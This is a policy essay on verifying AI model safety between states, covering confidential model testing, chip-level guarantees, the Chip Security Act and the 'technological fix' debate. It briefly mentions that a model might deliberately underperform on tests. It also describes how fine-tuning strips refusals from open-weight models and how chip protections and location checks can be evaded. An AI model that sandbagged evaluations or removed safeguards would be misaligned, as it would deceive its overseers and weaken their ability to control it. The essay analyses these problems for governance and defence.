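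Meta released the weights of Muse Glimmer, a model with 30 billion parameters, on 10 August 2026. The company said it had evaluated the model under its own rules for open-weight releases, according to The Indian Express' *Meta launches Muse Glimmer* (2026). Such an evaluation would answer Wallace and colleagues' objection only if it included retraining the model for harmful uses.

Two months later Meta described a model that would probably have failed a test like OpenAI's. Help Net Security's *Meta outlines Muse Wonder safeguards for AI agents acting on your behalf* (2026) reports that Meta could not rule out that, without safeguards, Muse Wonder would reach the company's high-risk threshold for chemical and biological misuse. With them, Meta judged the remaining risk moderate or lower. Meta offers the model through its own services, where it can keep the safeguards in place.

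Independent researchers, including Hossain and colleagues, test many open-weight models against tampering, but they usually have to wait until the weights are public. Governments can get access earlier. President Trump has signed an order for a voluntary framework that lets developers give the American government their most advanced models for up to 30 days before releasing them to trusted partners. The American government can use this access to check American companies, but the access gives other governments no evidence.

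### What another state would need to see

If China had to rely on an American test of an American model, or the reverse, the relying government would first need to know that the tested weights were the ones released. Wallace and colleagues tested a near-final version of gpt-oss, while the model card gives results for the released one. On practical biological knowledge, the altered model scores one point above o3 in the paper but below it in the model card. Such a small difference hardly matters when everyone is honest, but a dishonest supplier could submit a weak version for testing and release a stronger one.

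If the safeguard is data filtering, the officials would also need the training data or some proof of what the supplier left out. Testing the finished model cannot show this, since a wrong answer may mean that the model lacks the knowledge or only that the tester failed to elicit it. Inspectors could not read all the data, because a model like gpt-oss, for example, is trained on trillions of tokens. They could run an agreed search program over the data and read a sample, but they would still see material that companies guard closely. They would then need evidence that the supplier trained the model on that data and nothing else.

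A supplier that knows the test questions in advance can train its model to answer them badly, so the other state should write some questions itself and keep them secret. But questions about biological weapons may reveal what that state's own experts know or fear, so both sides have something to hide from each other during the test.

The testers must also be skilled enough to find the worst case. OpenAI used its best internal training methods, and a foreign team with weaker methods might underestimate the danger. The people most likely to bring out a model's full abilities usually work for its supplier, which would prefer a reassuring result. Wallace and colleagues admit that even they may not have found the worst case, because they had little specialised data and used simple tools.

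Finally, the two governments would have to agree before testing on the score that blocks a release. The altered gpt-oss did better than a strong expert on practical knowledge but worse than the experts' most common answers, so a supplier that could choose the standard after seeing the results could decide whether its model passed. OpenAI's undisclosed thresholds might satisfy its own safety staff but would be of little use to a treaty partner.

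### Testing a model without handing it over

Scher and Thiergart describe how one country might test another's model while both keep their secrets. The main tool is a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a computer that is meant to keep data hidden even from the machine's owner.

1. Both sides read and approve the test program.
2. The supplier loads the model's weights in encrypted form, and the tester loads the questions in the same way.
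3. The protected hardware runs only the approved program and releases only the agreed result, such as a score.
4. It also calculates a fingerprint, called a hash, of the weights and code. This is a short string of characters that changes if anyone alters even one number. The chip signs the fingerprint with a secret key.
5. When the supplier releases or deploys the model, inspectors take a new fingerprint and compare the two.

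The last step is easy for an open-weight model, because anyone can calculate the fingerprint of a published file. For a closed model, the supplier's computers would need similar protected hardware so that inspectors could confirm which model was answering customers.

Inspectors could also use fingerprints to link a model to its training run. They would repeat part of the run on the declared data and check that they obtained the same weights. Repeating 1 per cent of the run that produced gpt-oss-120b would take about 21,000 chip-hours, or a day on 875 H100s. The match would have to be exact, since even the smallest numerical difference changes the fingerprint. Scher and Thiergart also suggest secure records of every change to a model, which could show that the released version differs only slightly from the tested one. OpenAI's tests of a near-final version would have needed such a record,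 because the fingerprints of the tested and released versions would not have matched.

Scher and Thiergart call these methods "nearly solved in theory" for basic evaluations. Engineers know how to encrypt data, calculate fingerprints and restrict what a chip runs, and Nvidia already sells AI chips with a protected mode. The unsolved problem is how to protect a chip from a government that has it in its own laboratory. Nvidia did not design the protected mode to withstand advanced physical attacks, and AI chips have had too little testing in real use for anyone to be confident they are secure. An attacker who extracted the secret key could sign a false fingerprint, and one who broke into the protected area could steal the weights or the questions.

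When Scher and Thiergart wrote in late 2024, the H100's protected mode worked with only one chip at a time. The compressed gpt-oss-120b fits on one 80-gigabyte chip, so this limit would not have prevented a simple set of questions, but it would have made malicious fine-tuning impractical because that takes far more computing. They expected fingerprint matching to be ready in one to four years but were unsure whether existing chips could ever be secure enough. If the chips have flaws that can't be repaired, replacements could take several years.

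Even perfect hardware would not make the tests good. The protected mode works well for a fixed set of questions, but in worst-case testing, the testers study each result and then decide what to try next. Both governments would have to approve each new program and agree on what the testers could see. For this work, Scher and Thiergart prefer inspectors in a data centre that both sides trust, or perhaps an AI system that the two sides build together to run the tests. They also warn that a developer, or a sufficiently advanced model, might deliberately perform badly, and that ruling this out may be impossible.

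### Whether the check is less intrusive

A safeguard might mainly replace the monitoring of recipients, which could last for as long as they use the shared model. A test before release involves one supplier for a few weeks. Replacing monitoring with this test would greatly reduce the intrusion on recipients, of whom there may be dozens.

The risk to the supplier depends on what the other side wants to check. The weights of an open-weight model will soon be public, so showing them to foreign testers a month early adds little risk if the model passes. If it fails, the testers have a copy of a dangerous model that the supplier will now keep private. Secure hardware would be most useful in that case. The testers may also have learned how to make the model more harmful. OpenAI did not release the weights of its altered version and described its methods only in general terms, but a foreign inspector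 would need the details to judge them. The consultants of 1946 accepted a similar risk when they wanted the international authority to study atomic explosives.

Checking the training data is more intrusive. An inspector can measure the enrichment of a uranium sample without learning how the plant works, but nobody has an equivalent measurement for a model trained on filtered data. Proving that the supplier left certain data out requires access to the data and to part of the training process. The United States and China would each have to give the other this access at its leading developers, and both might find it easier to accept monitoring of recipients.

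Unlike a measurement of uranium enrichment, a test of a model can also go out of date. It shows only what the testers could achieve at the time, and better training methods may later make the same weights more dangerous. The parties could schedule new tests of a closed model and withdraw it if it failed, but they could not withdraw a model whose weights had already been published.

A limited version seems feasible before the hardware improves. Suppliers of open-weight models could give foreign testers access to the near-final weights, under guard in a data centre that both sides trust, without disclosing the training data. Thirty days might be enough for testers whose tools and questions were ready. The testers' state would learn roughly how dangerous the model was in skilled hands, which is the evidence OpenAI relied on for gpt-oss. It would not learn whether filtering had worked as the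 supplier claimed, so it would have little reason to relax any inspection that depended on that claim.

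## Guarantees built into AI chips

A safeguard inside a shared model affects only the people who receive that model. Some researchers want to put safeguards in AI chips instead, where they would also bind a state that trains its own models. These safeguards, called hardware-enabled guarantees, are mechanisms on a chip that prove or limit what its owner does with it.

The most detailed design comes from three connected papers commissioned by ARIA, a British public research funder. In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) argue that rival states might accept an inspector who reported only whether each side was complying, but would not agree on who the inspector should be. They propose building a device into the chip to do the inspector's job. The guarantees are "flexible" because the parties could reprogram the device as the technology and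 the rules changed.

### How a chip could prove or refuse a use

The device has two parts. A guarantee processor sits between the AI chip and everything outside it. It can read the data and instructions passing in either direction, and encrypt or sign whatever leaves. A sealed enclosure surrounds the AI chip, its memory and the guarantee processor. If the enclosure's sensors detect tampering, it erases the secret key that the guarantee processor uses to sign its reports, so the device can no longer produce reports that others will trust. The enclosure could also blow microscopic fuses that ruin the AI chip.

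The guarantee processor proves past use with signed records called receipts. Suppose three chips share a small training job.

1. Each chip's guarantee processor counts the operations its chip performs and signs a receipt. The three receipts show 2, 3 and 4 × 10²⁰ operations.
2. Each receipt travels with the half-finished result to the next chip, so that the processors can trace where the work came from and avoid counting any of it twice.
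3. At the end the processors add up the receipts, which come to 9 × 10²⁰.
4. The owner gives the other side a shorter receipt, which states only that the model took fewer than 10²² operations.

The MIRI draft treaty requires a state to get permission for training runs above 10²² operations. With a receipt showing that a run stayed below this threshold, the owner could prove compliance without showing inspectors the code, the data or even the exact total. Receipts could also carry fingerprints of the training data, so a supplier could later prove which documents it had used. An auditor might still have to read the documents to know whether any were dangerous.

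Proving that chips were not used for something requires accounting for all their time. Over 30 days, 1,000 chips have 720,000 chip-hours. If receipts show that the chips spent 690,000 of these answering customers and were idle for the other 30,000, no time is left for a secret training run on those machines. The proof does not cover chips that the owner has not declared.

The guarantee processor would limit future use by refusing to pass on the data for a forbidden computation. It might block any training run above a set size, or demand a licence that some authority renews. It could also require a software update every three months and stop the chip if none arrived. Alternatively, an owner could make a binding commitment, locking its own chips into a rule for a fixed period in a way that others can verify. If two governments made one-year commitments and renewed them every six months, a government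 that planned to quit would have to miss a renewal six months before its chips were free. Unlike the notice period in a treaty, this delay would apply even to a government that gave no notice, provided that it could not break the device.

Guarantees about a chip's future use need stronger physical protection than reports of its past use, according to *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025). To verify past use, an enclosure only has to show signs of tampering when an inspector looks at it. An enclosure that protects a limit on future use has to disable the chip before an attacker gets through, because a government that has decided to leave an agreement openly does not care whether inspectors find broken seals.

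A chip that only issues receipts is an instrument of inspection, like the sealed seismic stations of 1963, while one that refuses to run forbidden work is a built-in safeguard. Neither can detect a user's intentions. Petrie and colleagues note that a chip cannot distinguish a search for flaws in a computer system meant to repair them from one meant to exploit them. A developer might also get around a limit by training several networks that each stay below it and combining them afterwards. Petrie and colleagues expect the combined system to perform worse than a single large network, and suggest that the parties allow for this method when they set the limit.

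### Agreements that verify and agreements that enforce

Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, describe two kinds of comprehensive agreement. Under a verification-based agreement, states use receipts issued by their chips to show one another that they are complying. The chips will still run anything, but a state that breaks the rules or stops reporting faces retaliation. Under a ruleset-based agreement, the chips themselves block forbidden work, and they accept a new set of rules only if all the main states, or a large majority of them, have signed it.

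Rules enforced by the chips themselves would make some inspection unnecessary. The rules would still apply to a smuggled chip, so the parties would have less reason to track every chip and its owner. No government could remove the rules from its existing chips if it changed its mind. A country with its own chip industry could escape them only by making new chips without the mechanism, which would take time and which other states might notice.

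But enforcement could make a secret violation more dangerous. If one government found a flaw that let it remove the limits on all its chips at once, the other governments' chips would still be restricted, and the cheating government could refuse to sign any update that lifted those restrictions. Under the warning-time rule, the safeguard would have lengthened the other governments' response time. Under a verification-based agreement, they could start racing as soon as they discovered the cheating. For this reason, Aarne and Petrie think a verification-based agreement would probably be more stable, as long as states could not do irreparable harm within hours of defecting.

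They support this with a simple model of two rival blocs. By their reckoning neither would defect if three things held: the first to defect had at most a 75 per cent chance of winning the race, an uncontrolled race carried at least a 10 per cent risk of catastrophe, and winning was worth no more than about one and a half times the existing balance of power. A rough calculation shows why these figures are close to the limit. Count the existing balance as 1, and both defeat and catastrophe as 0. Defecting is then worth

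0.9 × 0.75 × 1.5 ≈ 1.01

which is about the same as staying in. If a government put the risk of catastrophe at 2 per cent, the value of defecting would rise to 1.10. So the agreement depends on both governments believing that the race is dangerous, and no chip can supply that belief.

Enforced rules also raise an objection about sovereignty. If a chip needs a foreign licence to keep running, whoever issues the licence can switch the chip off. Aarne and Petrie suggest making a licence from any one of several major states sufficient, so that no chip could be disabled unless all of them agreed. They also suggest that the chips always allow a minimum amount of computing.

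### Inspection moves to the factory

David Dalrymple, one of Petrie's co-authors, originated the idea, and his first version needed almost no inspection. The chips would enforce the rules so reliably that no authority would have to know who owned them or where they were. This is close to what the consultants of 1946 meant by a safe activity, one that could not contribute to a bomb whatever its operators intended. In their 2025 paper, Petrie, Dalrymple and their colleagues consider that version probably infeasible, at least at first. No one could justify that much trust in a new device, so inspectors would have to check some of the chips from time to time, which would require a register of owners and locations.

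Someone must also verify that the device in each chip matches the design the parties approved. Aarne and Petrie propose that an international body monitor production through cameras and resident staff, with perhaps one person from each major bloc on site at all times. The body would vet the workforce for links to intelligence agencies and might lock the machines that make guarantee processors to print only the approved design. Somebody other than the manufacturer would test every guarantee processor at a randomly chosen laboratory. Sealed packaging would protect the parts between sites, and customers would receive a random mix of finished chips so that nobody could arrange to buy a batch that had been tampered with.

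Testers would then take a small random sample of finished chips, provoke the self-destruct mechanism and compare detailed images of the circuits with the design. Aarne and Petrie suggest testing one chip in 1,000. If testers examine a fraction p of the chips, and n of them are doctored, the chance of catching at least one is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

For 1,000 doctored chips this comes to 63 per cent. (Their footnote gives the right formula and the right figure, but labels the formula as the probability that the testers sample none of the doctored chips. That probability is (1 − p)ⁿ, or 37 per cent.)

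| Doctored chips | Chance of catching one or more, testing 1 in 1,000 | Chance of catching one or more, testing 3 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 63% | 95% |
| 100 | 10% | 26% |
| 10 | 1% | 3% |
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.3% |

Testing three chips in 1,000 would cost little, since the factory would lose only 0.3 per cent of its output even if the tests destroyed the chips. To have a 95 per cent chance of catching a batch of 100 doctored chips, testers would have to examine, and perhaps destroy, about 3 per cent of output. All these figures assume that testers recognise every doctored chip they examine. Aarne and Petrie would save money by imaging only some of the sampled chips. If a flaw showed up only in the images, and testers imaged half the sample, the 63 per cent chance of detection would fall to 39 per cent.

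How much a small batch of doctored chips matters depends on the treaty. With 100 doctored H100s, a government could break the MIRI draft's ban on large training runs within four months, and factory sampling at the suggested rate would miss a batch of that size nine times out of ten. Breaking a treaty that limits only the largest models would take thousands of doctored chips, which factory sampling would probably catch. If a government kept doctoring small batches, its chance of escaping detection would fall to 37 per cent after ten batches of 100.

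Outside the factory, Aarne and Petrie ask for registers of equipped chips, other powerful AI chips, data centres, chip factories and some chipmaking machines, with random visits to each. National intelligence agencies would look for signs of anything left off the registers, such as unexplained new buildings or sudden changes in AI researchers' habits. The register of chips would be unnecessary only if the enclosures were perfect, the rules blocked every violation and nobody feared the use of chips without the mechanism. Aarne and Petrie consider this very unlikely when states first rely on the technology.

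This list is about as long as the one in the MIRI draft, which also has a register, monitored factories and inspectors in data centres. The advantage is that inspectors see less, since checking seals and serial numbers reveals much less than reading training code. There are also few factories to monitor, because one Taiwanese firm makes most of the leading chips. The arrangement resembles the control of low-enriched uranium, which also depends on close checks at the plants that make it. However, chip factories have secrets too, and countries that, as customers, have accepted foreign staff in their data centres may object to them in a plant that also makes chips for weapons.

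### Chips already sold

A rule requiring the device in every new AI chip would leave millions of older chips without it. Petrie and Aarne estimate that chip designers would need one to four years to add the device to all the leading designs. The previous generation would then remain useful for the most advanced work for another 2.7 to 3.9 years. In total, equipped chips would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to displace the others.

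Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, reaches a similar figure using an earlier estimate that development would take 18 months to four years and that the chips would take another four years to become widespread. Ansari rated 20 proposed hardware mechanisms for feasibility and found that those most needed to verify a treaty are the least mature. The H100 already has counters for operations and power use, but its makers intended them for finding faults, and whoever controls the chip's firmware (its built-in software) can access them. Ansari also warns that states have limited time to act, because the plan depends on chip production staying concentrated among a few producers. If China builds its own supply chain in the next eight years, the number of factories to monitor will grow just as the equipped chips become common.

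In the meantime, Aarne and Petrie suggest a census of existing chips based on the makers' sales records, followed by a recall of some of them to add a guarantee processor. An engineer could replace a server's network card with one that contains the processor, or plug the processor into a spare slot. This would be quicker than redesigning the chip, but an attacker could more easily separate the processor from the chip it was guarding. Another stopgap is to use the protected mode on current chips to sign records of the software they ran. These records could support claims about past work, but owners could still run other software without the checks.

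A census would also be incomplete if governments pressed companies to falsify their records. Aarne and Petrie, who would exempt consumer graphics cards, think inspectors could reduce the missing computing power to roughly what people could get from those cards. That gap may be tolerable for a limit on very large training runs, but it leaves room for retraining downloaded models, which needs only a few chips for a few days.

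### Trusting a rival's design

States also have reason to worry about a device designed by a rival. Aarne and Petrie recall the suspicion that the US National Security Agency deliberately weakened two American encryption standards, DES and Dual_EC_DRBG. A Chinese engineer would fear a similar weakness in an American guarantee processor, where it would be worse because the processor would have access to everything that entered or left the chip.

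Publishing the design would help, because each side could compare scans of randomly chosen chips with the published version. But a published design may contain a weakness that nobody spots. Aarne and Petrie therefore suggest that the two sides design the device together and justify each choice to each other, particularly for the enclosure, since experts cannot formally prove that a physical barrier is sound.

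If the two sides could not work together, each could build its own guarantee processor to the same specification. Every chip would contain both processors and lock itself whenever their results differed. Each side could also add its own enclosure, one inside the other. Neither side would then have to trust the other's parts, although a faulty or malicious processor could still stop the chip. Aarne and Petrie guess that this might raise the cost of the security measures from 5 to 10 per cent of the price of the chip, which they think buyers could bear.

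Alternatively, each bloc could design the enclosures for its rival's chips, since it would want them to be hard to open. This would not work for the guarantee processor, because the designing bloc might build in a hidden way to shut down the rival's computers.

Nobody has shown that an enclosure can withstand attack by a government laboratory. Petrie and Aarne found four security devices on sale with the highest American rating for physical protection. Nobody had publicly broken any of them, though an older IBM model had been broken, and it was unclear how well they would resist attack by a state. These devices protect small processors that handle encryption keys. An AI chip produces far more heat, which its enclosure must let out. An attacker may not have to open the enclosure, because on some chips a brief disturbance of the voltage at the right moment makes the processor accept software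 it should reject.

Ansari argues that the parties should not demand perfection but should adopt the IAEA's standard, under which tampering leaves evidence that inspectors can find. Petrie and Aarne take a similar view of verification. Some Cold War seals could be broken, but a government that wanted to use thousands of chips would have to break thousands of seals without leaving a trace on any that inspectors later examined. This reasoning is sound for large violations, and it depends on continuing inspection. It offers little assurance where a single compromised chip does the damage, or where one software flaw affects every chip, because a state would have to discover that flaw only once, whereas it has to enrich every kilogram of uranium for a bomb.

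### The Chip Security Act

Governments are closest to adopting a much simpler mechanism, which shows roughly where an exported chip is. The United States restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China, but smugglers have moved them there through other countries. The US Department of Justice said in 2025 that one network had smuggled at least $160 million worth of H100 and H200 chips in about eight months. At the price MIRI gives for H100s, that is roughly 5,000 chips.

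Members of Congress introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed it 42 to 0 in March 2026. Accounts differ on what it requires. Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*, which relays a congressional press release, says the Commerce Department would have to introduce location verification. According to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026), the bill does not force companies to install location tracking or remote shut-off, accepts some existing business practices as security mechanisms, and lets the Commerce Secretary waive requirements that would harm American competitiveness.

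The committee's text supports the second reading. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the text's definition of a chip security mechanism, which covers software, firmware, hardware and physical measures, including "periodic on-site audits or inventories" at the approved destination. The Commerce Department would choose among these and would have a year after the law took effect to require one. It could demand only techniques that were feasible on the day the law was enacted, which rules out a guarantee processor because none will be ready by then.

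In early December 2026 the bill was not yet law. Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* that congressional leaders had approved attaching it to the annual defence bill, which has passed every year for half a century. By then the chip bill called for "location tracking or inventory monitoring" on advanced chips sent abroad.

The industry's public doubts about whether chips can be tracked have weakened. In March, the Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, wrote that the tracking requirements were new, untested and perhaps infeasible. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), relaying MIT Technology Review, reports that Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor of the bill, later said Nvidia's staff had told him in technical discussions that of course they could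 do it. Foster has nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. On 30 November, Nvidia announced that cloud firms outside the United States that rent out its chips would have to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track where processors are for American government audits. This suggests that some form of tracking is feasible, but it does not show that tracking would work against a determined smuggler, because software is the easiest layer for an owner to modify or replace.

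### What a location check can show

A location check relies on the speed of light. A trusted server sends the chip a message, the chip signs a reply with its secret key, and the server times the exchange. Signals in optical fibre cover about 200 kilometres in a millisecond. If a server in Singapore gets the reply within 10 milliseconds, the signal has travelled at most 2,000 kilometres there and back, so the chip is within 1,000 kilometres. The Chinese island of Hainan is about 2,000 kilometres from Singapore, so the chip cannot be there. Network delays can make a chip seem farther away than it is, but never closer. Petrie and colleagues say the result is usually precise only to the country level, which is enough for an export rule and reveals little about the owner.

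Location checks fail if a smuggler extracts a chip's secret key and leaves a small computer in Singapore to answer in place of the chip in Shenzhen. Petrie and colleagues therefore think the checks would be much more trustworthy inside a tamper-proof enclosure. The checks also do not show who is using a chip. A Chinese company can rent computing time in Malaysia on chips that pass every check. Congress and the Commerce Department are dealing with such rentals through separate rules.

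An end-use visit, in which an auditor checks whether the goods are at the buyer's site, answers some of these questions better. The auditor can read serial numbers, look for opened cases and ask who the customers are. But visits require staff and travel, and the exporting country learns only where the chips were that day. Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, reasonably objects that the word "periodic" does not require audits to be random or at short notice, so a buyer could borrow chips or hide evidence before the auditors came. The IAEA makes surprise visits to fuel factories to prevent this kind of deception.

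A server could check the location of every chip daily at almost no cost, and these checks would work better combined with on-site inspections. A chip that does not respond may be broken, unplugged or in another country, and an inspector could visit the site to find out which. If most chips responded reliably, location checks could replace routine visits. Inspectors would then investigate only the unexplained cases, and they would need to be able to arrive quickly.

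None of this would verify compliance with an agreement. The Act serves a unilateral export control, the exporting country runs the checks, and buyers cannot run similar checks on chips in the United States. A mutual version would need servers and signing keys that neither side controlled alone. Still, engineers might learn from exported chips how often the checks fail and how smugglers attack them. Petrie and colleagues think that export controls and demand for better protection of models could motivate much of the early development.

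### Whether chip guarantees would allow freer sharing of models

Some people hope such chips would let countries share powerful models more freely. Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, argues that restricting open-weight models pushes users towards smuggled chips, local copies and foreign suppliers, where nobody can monitor their use. Gomes, an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, is particularly concerned about countries that cannot train their own models. Only 39 countries host public cloud computing regions, and only 30 of these offer AI chips. Gomes proposes letting weights circulate widely and monitoring compliance where people run them, using chips that report what they run. An international body similar to the IAEA would oversee the system.

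Gomes is right that restrictions on distribution leave much of the problem unsolved. Researchers stripped the safeguards from a closed OpenAI model through the company's own fine-tuning service, with ten examples and for less than 20 cents. But the small scale of the attack also counts against Gomes's proposal that chips should log training runs and cap the work of any computer that does not report. A retraining job that takes a few chip-hours would fit under almost any cap. Aarne and Petrie would exempt consumer graphics cards, and they accept that malicious users could fine-tune models on them. They consider this tolerable because such users would be unlikely to obtain a powerful model's weights, but that reasoning does not apply to models with open weights.

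Petrie and colleagues favour a design for sharing models called controlled deployment, which is a kind of closed release. The supplier encrypts the weights so that only approved chips can decrypt them, and those chips run the model only with its safeguards in place. The recipient can use the model privately, and the supplier can give up the power to withdraw it, without either side having to monitor the other. If a government would otherwise want inspectors to follow how recipients used its best model, a chip guarantee could replace a good deal of that inspection.

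Controlled deployment would do less for the countries that concern Gomes most. They want models that run on ordinary servers and that they can adapt to their own languages and laws, whereas controlled deployment requires expensive approved chips and allows only the changes that the supplier permits. It also demands the most from the enclosure. Aarne and Petrie note that an attacker who wants to copy a model out of the protected system may need to compromise only one device. The copied weights would then be as hard to control as any others on the internet. Testing one chip in 1,000 at the factory would have only a 1 in 1,000 chance of catching a single doctored chip.

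## Technical fixes as a reason to skip institutional control

Aarne and Petrie wanted registers, factory monitors and random visits alongside the devices in AI chips. A government that dislikes inspection could adopt the devices, drop the rest and tell its voters that it had dealt with the problem. Baruch had a similar worry in 1946, when he warned that the public overestimated denaturing. The argument has four steps:

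1. Experts announce a technical fix for a dangerous technology.
2. Officials and voters then feel less need for an institution to control it.
3. Governments do not build the institution, or they let an existing one decay.
4. The fix fails, and nothing stands behind it.

It is fairly easy to find out whether a fix failed, but much harder to show that the fix was the reason governments built no institution, because they may never have intended to build one. The trade in reprocessing plants comes closest to such a case, but even there the mistaken belief about plutonium was probably only one of several influences.

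### Weinberg's technological fix

Alvin Weinberg, a physicist who directed Oak Ridge National Laboratory, coined the term "technological fix" in 1965, according to *Alvin Weinberg and the Promotion of the Technological Fix* (Johnston, 2018). In *Can Technology Replace Social Engineering?* (1966), Weinberg asked whether engineers could find devices that would remove a social problem without changing anyone's attitudes, or at least make it easier to solve. People who worry that technical fixes become an excuse to skip institutional control usually have the first kind of device in mind, while people who defend built-in safeguards usually mean the second.

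Weinberg thought social problems were hard because solving them meant persuading many people to behave differently. His favourite new fix was the intrauterine contraceptive device, which a woman has to accept only once, unlike the pill, which she has to remember every day. Built-in safeguards appeal to negotiators for much the same reason. If a government accepts fuel it cannot use in a bomb, it decides once and does not have to keep honouring a promise not to misuse bomb-grade fuel.

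He also suggested that the hydrogen bomb might be the nearest thing to a quick fix for war, because it left leaders no rational alternative to peace. He admitted that this peace was "metastable", meaning that a large enough disturbance would end it. His remedies were two more technical fixes, civil defence to blunt an attack and cheap nuclear energy to narrow the gap between rich and poor countries. He did not mention arms control treaties. Anyone who reasons this way can respond to each flaw in a fix with another fix and never consider institutional control.

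Weinberg gave a reason why governments choose technical fixes over institutional control even in good faith. He wrote that the apparatus they had most readily to hand was the great federal laboratories, which were "technologically, not socially oriented". Similarly, governments today can pay existing laboratories and chip companies to work on AI safeguards, but there is no international inspectorate for them to fund.

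Yet Weinberg conceded most of what his critics would say. He accepted that technological solutions tended to be incomplete and to replace one social problem with another, and that adopting one took a social decision. Technology "will never replace social engineering", he wrote, but it could give reformers more choices and buy them time. Johnston reports that Weinberg had to work hard to convince his audiences, and himself, that the idea was sound. Johnston also quotes the historian Thomas Hughes, who concluded from later case studies that "most technological fixes leave us in a fix".

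### Weak support for control in 1946

Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, studied the early history of atomic energy for lessons about technologies such as AI. They judge that the American planners "allowed themselves to depend on a speculative technical fix", denaturing, and could plausibly have foreseen the mistake. This supports the first step of the excuse argument and part of the last, but their account of why the negotiations failed gives little support to the steps in between.

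Many of the officials who backed international control were never strongly committed to it. Some expected that holding talks would calm public fears, and that they could blame the Soviet Union if the talks failed. Secretary of State James Byrnes set up Acheson's committee partly to keep atomic diplomacy inside his own department. Baruch and his advisers thought their plan was the best the United States could offer. They preferred no deal to a compromise because they expected the country to stay ahead in atomic weapons for decades without one. President Truman had lost interest by mid-1946. Officials who did not want an institution could therefore satisfy the public by negotiating about one, without relying on denaturing.

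Polls from October 1945, five months before the public heard of denaturing, also suggest that demand for an institution was already weak. According to Zaidi and Dafoe, 17 per cent of Americans supported control through the UN Security Council, while 67 per cent wanted the major countries to agree never to use atomic bombs in war. Although the two questions were not strict alternatives, far more people supported a promise not to use the bomb than an institution to control it.

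Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure of the talks "overdetermined", meaning that several causes were each enough to produce it. American officials wanted the bomb to deter a Soviet attack on Europe, Stalin was committed to building his own, and any monitoring that satisfied the United States would have looked like a mortal threat to the Soviet Union. Zaidi and Dafoe doubt that better-informed policymaking would have changed the result. On this account, governments would not have built an institution for international control even without the idea of denaturing. Denaturing was also part of the most ambitious proposal for such an institution that anyone had made.

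General Groves's belief that the United States and its allies could monopolise the world's uranium probably weakened support for international control more than claims about denaturing did. He claimed in December 1945 that they already controlled 97 per cent of output, and he believed that the Soviet Union could not extract enough from its own poor ores. This helped persuade him, and through him Truman, that the American monopoly on the bomb would last for many years, so an arms race seemed a distant danger. Secrecy rules prevented colleagues who thought the Soviet Union could build a bomb much sooner from arguing with him openly, and the uranium-buying programme was itself a state secret. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949. This is a better example than denaturing of a technical claim serving as an excuse to skip control, although Groves had other reasons to oppose giving up the bomb.

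### The case for partial fixes

Inspection protects no one if no state will accept it. In 1963 the American and Soviet governments could not agree on a number of inspections and ended up with none. The consultants of 1946 expected governments to reject an authority that ran all of atomic energy, so they added denaturing to make the proposal more acceptable. Zaidi and Dafoe criticize denaturing harshly but agree with the idea behind it. They write that international control is easier when people can separate a technology's dangerous uses from its productive ones, provided the separation is clean, robust and verifiable.

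Low-enriched uranium is the best evidence for this reply, because its use reduced inspection without leading governments to abandon the IAEA, whose powers they later widened. Governments have relied on both inspectors and this built-in safeguard for half a century, and each would be less useful without the other.

Some simple arithmetic shows what the two sides disagree about. Let q be the chance that governments build an institution if nobody offers a fix, and r the chance if somebody does. Suppose the institution would prevent a share I of the harm, and the fix on its own a share s. Without the fix, the expected share prevented is qI. With it, the share is rI + (1 − r)s, leaving out any help the fix gives once the institution exists. Offering the fix is therefore worthwhile if

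(1 − r)s > (q − r)I

Suppose, for illustration, that the institution would prevent 80 per cent of the harm. If the fix cut the institution's chance of being created from 60 per cent to 30 per cent, the fix alone would have to prevent more than 34 per cent of the harm to be worth offering. If the fix cut that chance from 10 per cent to 5 per cent, it would have to prevent only a little over 4 per cent. So a weak fix can be worth offering when governments are unlikely to create an institution anyway, as was the case in 1946 if Zaidi and Dafoe are right. If the fix makes governments more likely to accept an institution, it is worth offering as long as it does some good.

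The calculation overstates the value of the fix if people trust it more than they should, because they may drop other precautions. In that case s could even be negative. A fix may also prevent a good deal of harm by amateurs but almost none by a government with its own laboratory.

A partial fix that buys time helps only if someone uses that time. Many people in 1963 would have called the partial test ban a first step, but a complete ban did not open for signature for another 33 years. Supporters of a partial fix for AI could promise in good faith that it is a first step, and the promise would be more credible if the agreement set a date for the next one.

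### Claims about safeguards in AI policy

The European Union comes closest to an official policy of replacing monitoring with built-in safeguards. In July 2025 it published a voluntary code to help developers of general-purpose AI models comply with its AI Act. According to *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025), because open-weight models are hard to monitor after release, the code encourages their developers to concentrate on safeguards before release, clear documentation and warnings to the people who will build on the models.

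This only partly fits the excuse argument, because regulators were not giving up monitoring they could have carried out, and the code accompanies a binding law. But the code relies heavily on safeguards that other researchers have removed quickly. Özcan and colleagues at the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, complain that when companies do have safety frameworks, "there's no way to verify either their implementation or effectiveness". They note that Meta released its most advanced open-weight models without publishing an assessment against its own framework.

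The nearest case among companies is OpenAI's release of gpt-oss. In the opinion article *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel object that OpenAI made the decision under its own internal rules and "without external oversight". They are right that nobody outside the company could have stopped the release, but OpenAI had not based its case for release on built-in safeguards. The company used its own judgement where no institution existed, which is a different problem from governments deciding not to build one because a technical fix seems to make it unnecessary.

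Özcan and colleagues report that users had published hundreds of versions of gpt-oss with its refusals removed, yet they consider it "far too early to dismiss" tamper-resistant designs and methods for erasing dangerous knowledge. They want companies to invest more in these, alongside shared release standards and better defences in fields such as biosecurity. Critics who say that safeguards are not enough on their own often want stronger ones as well.

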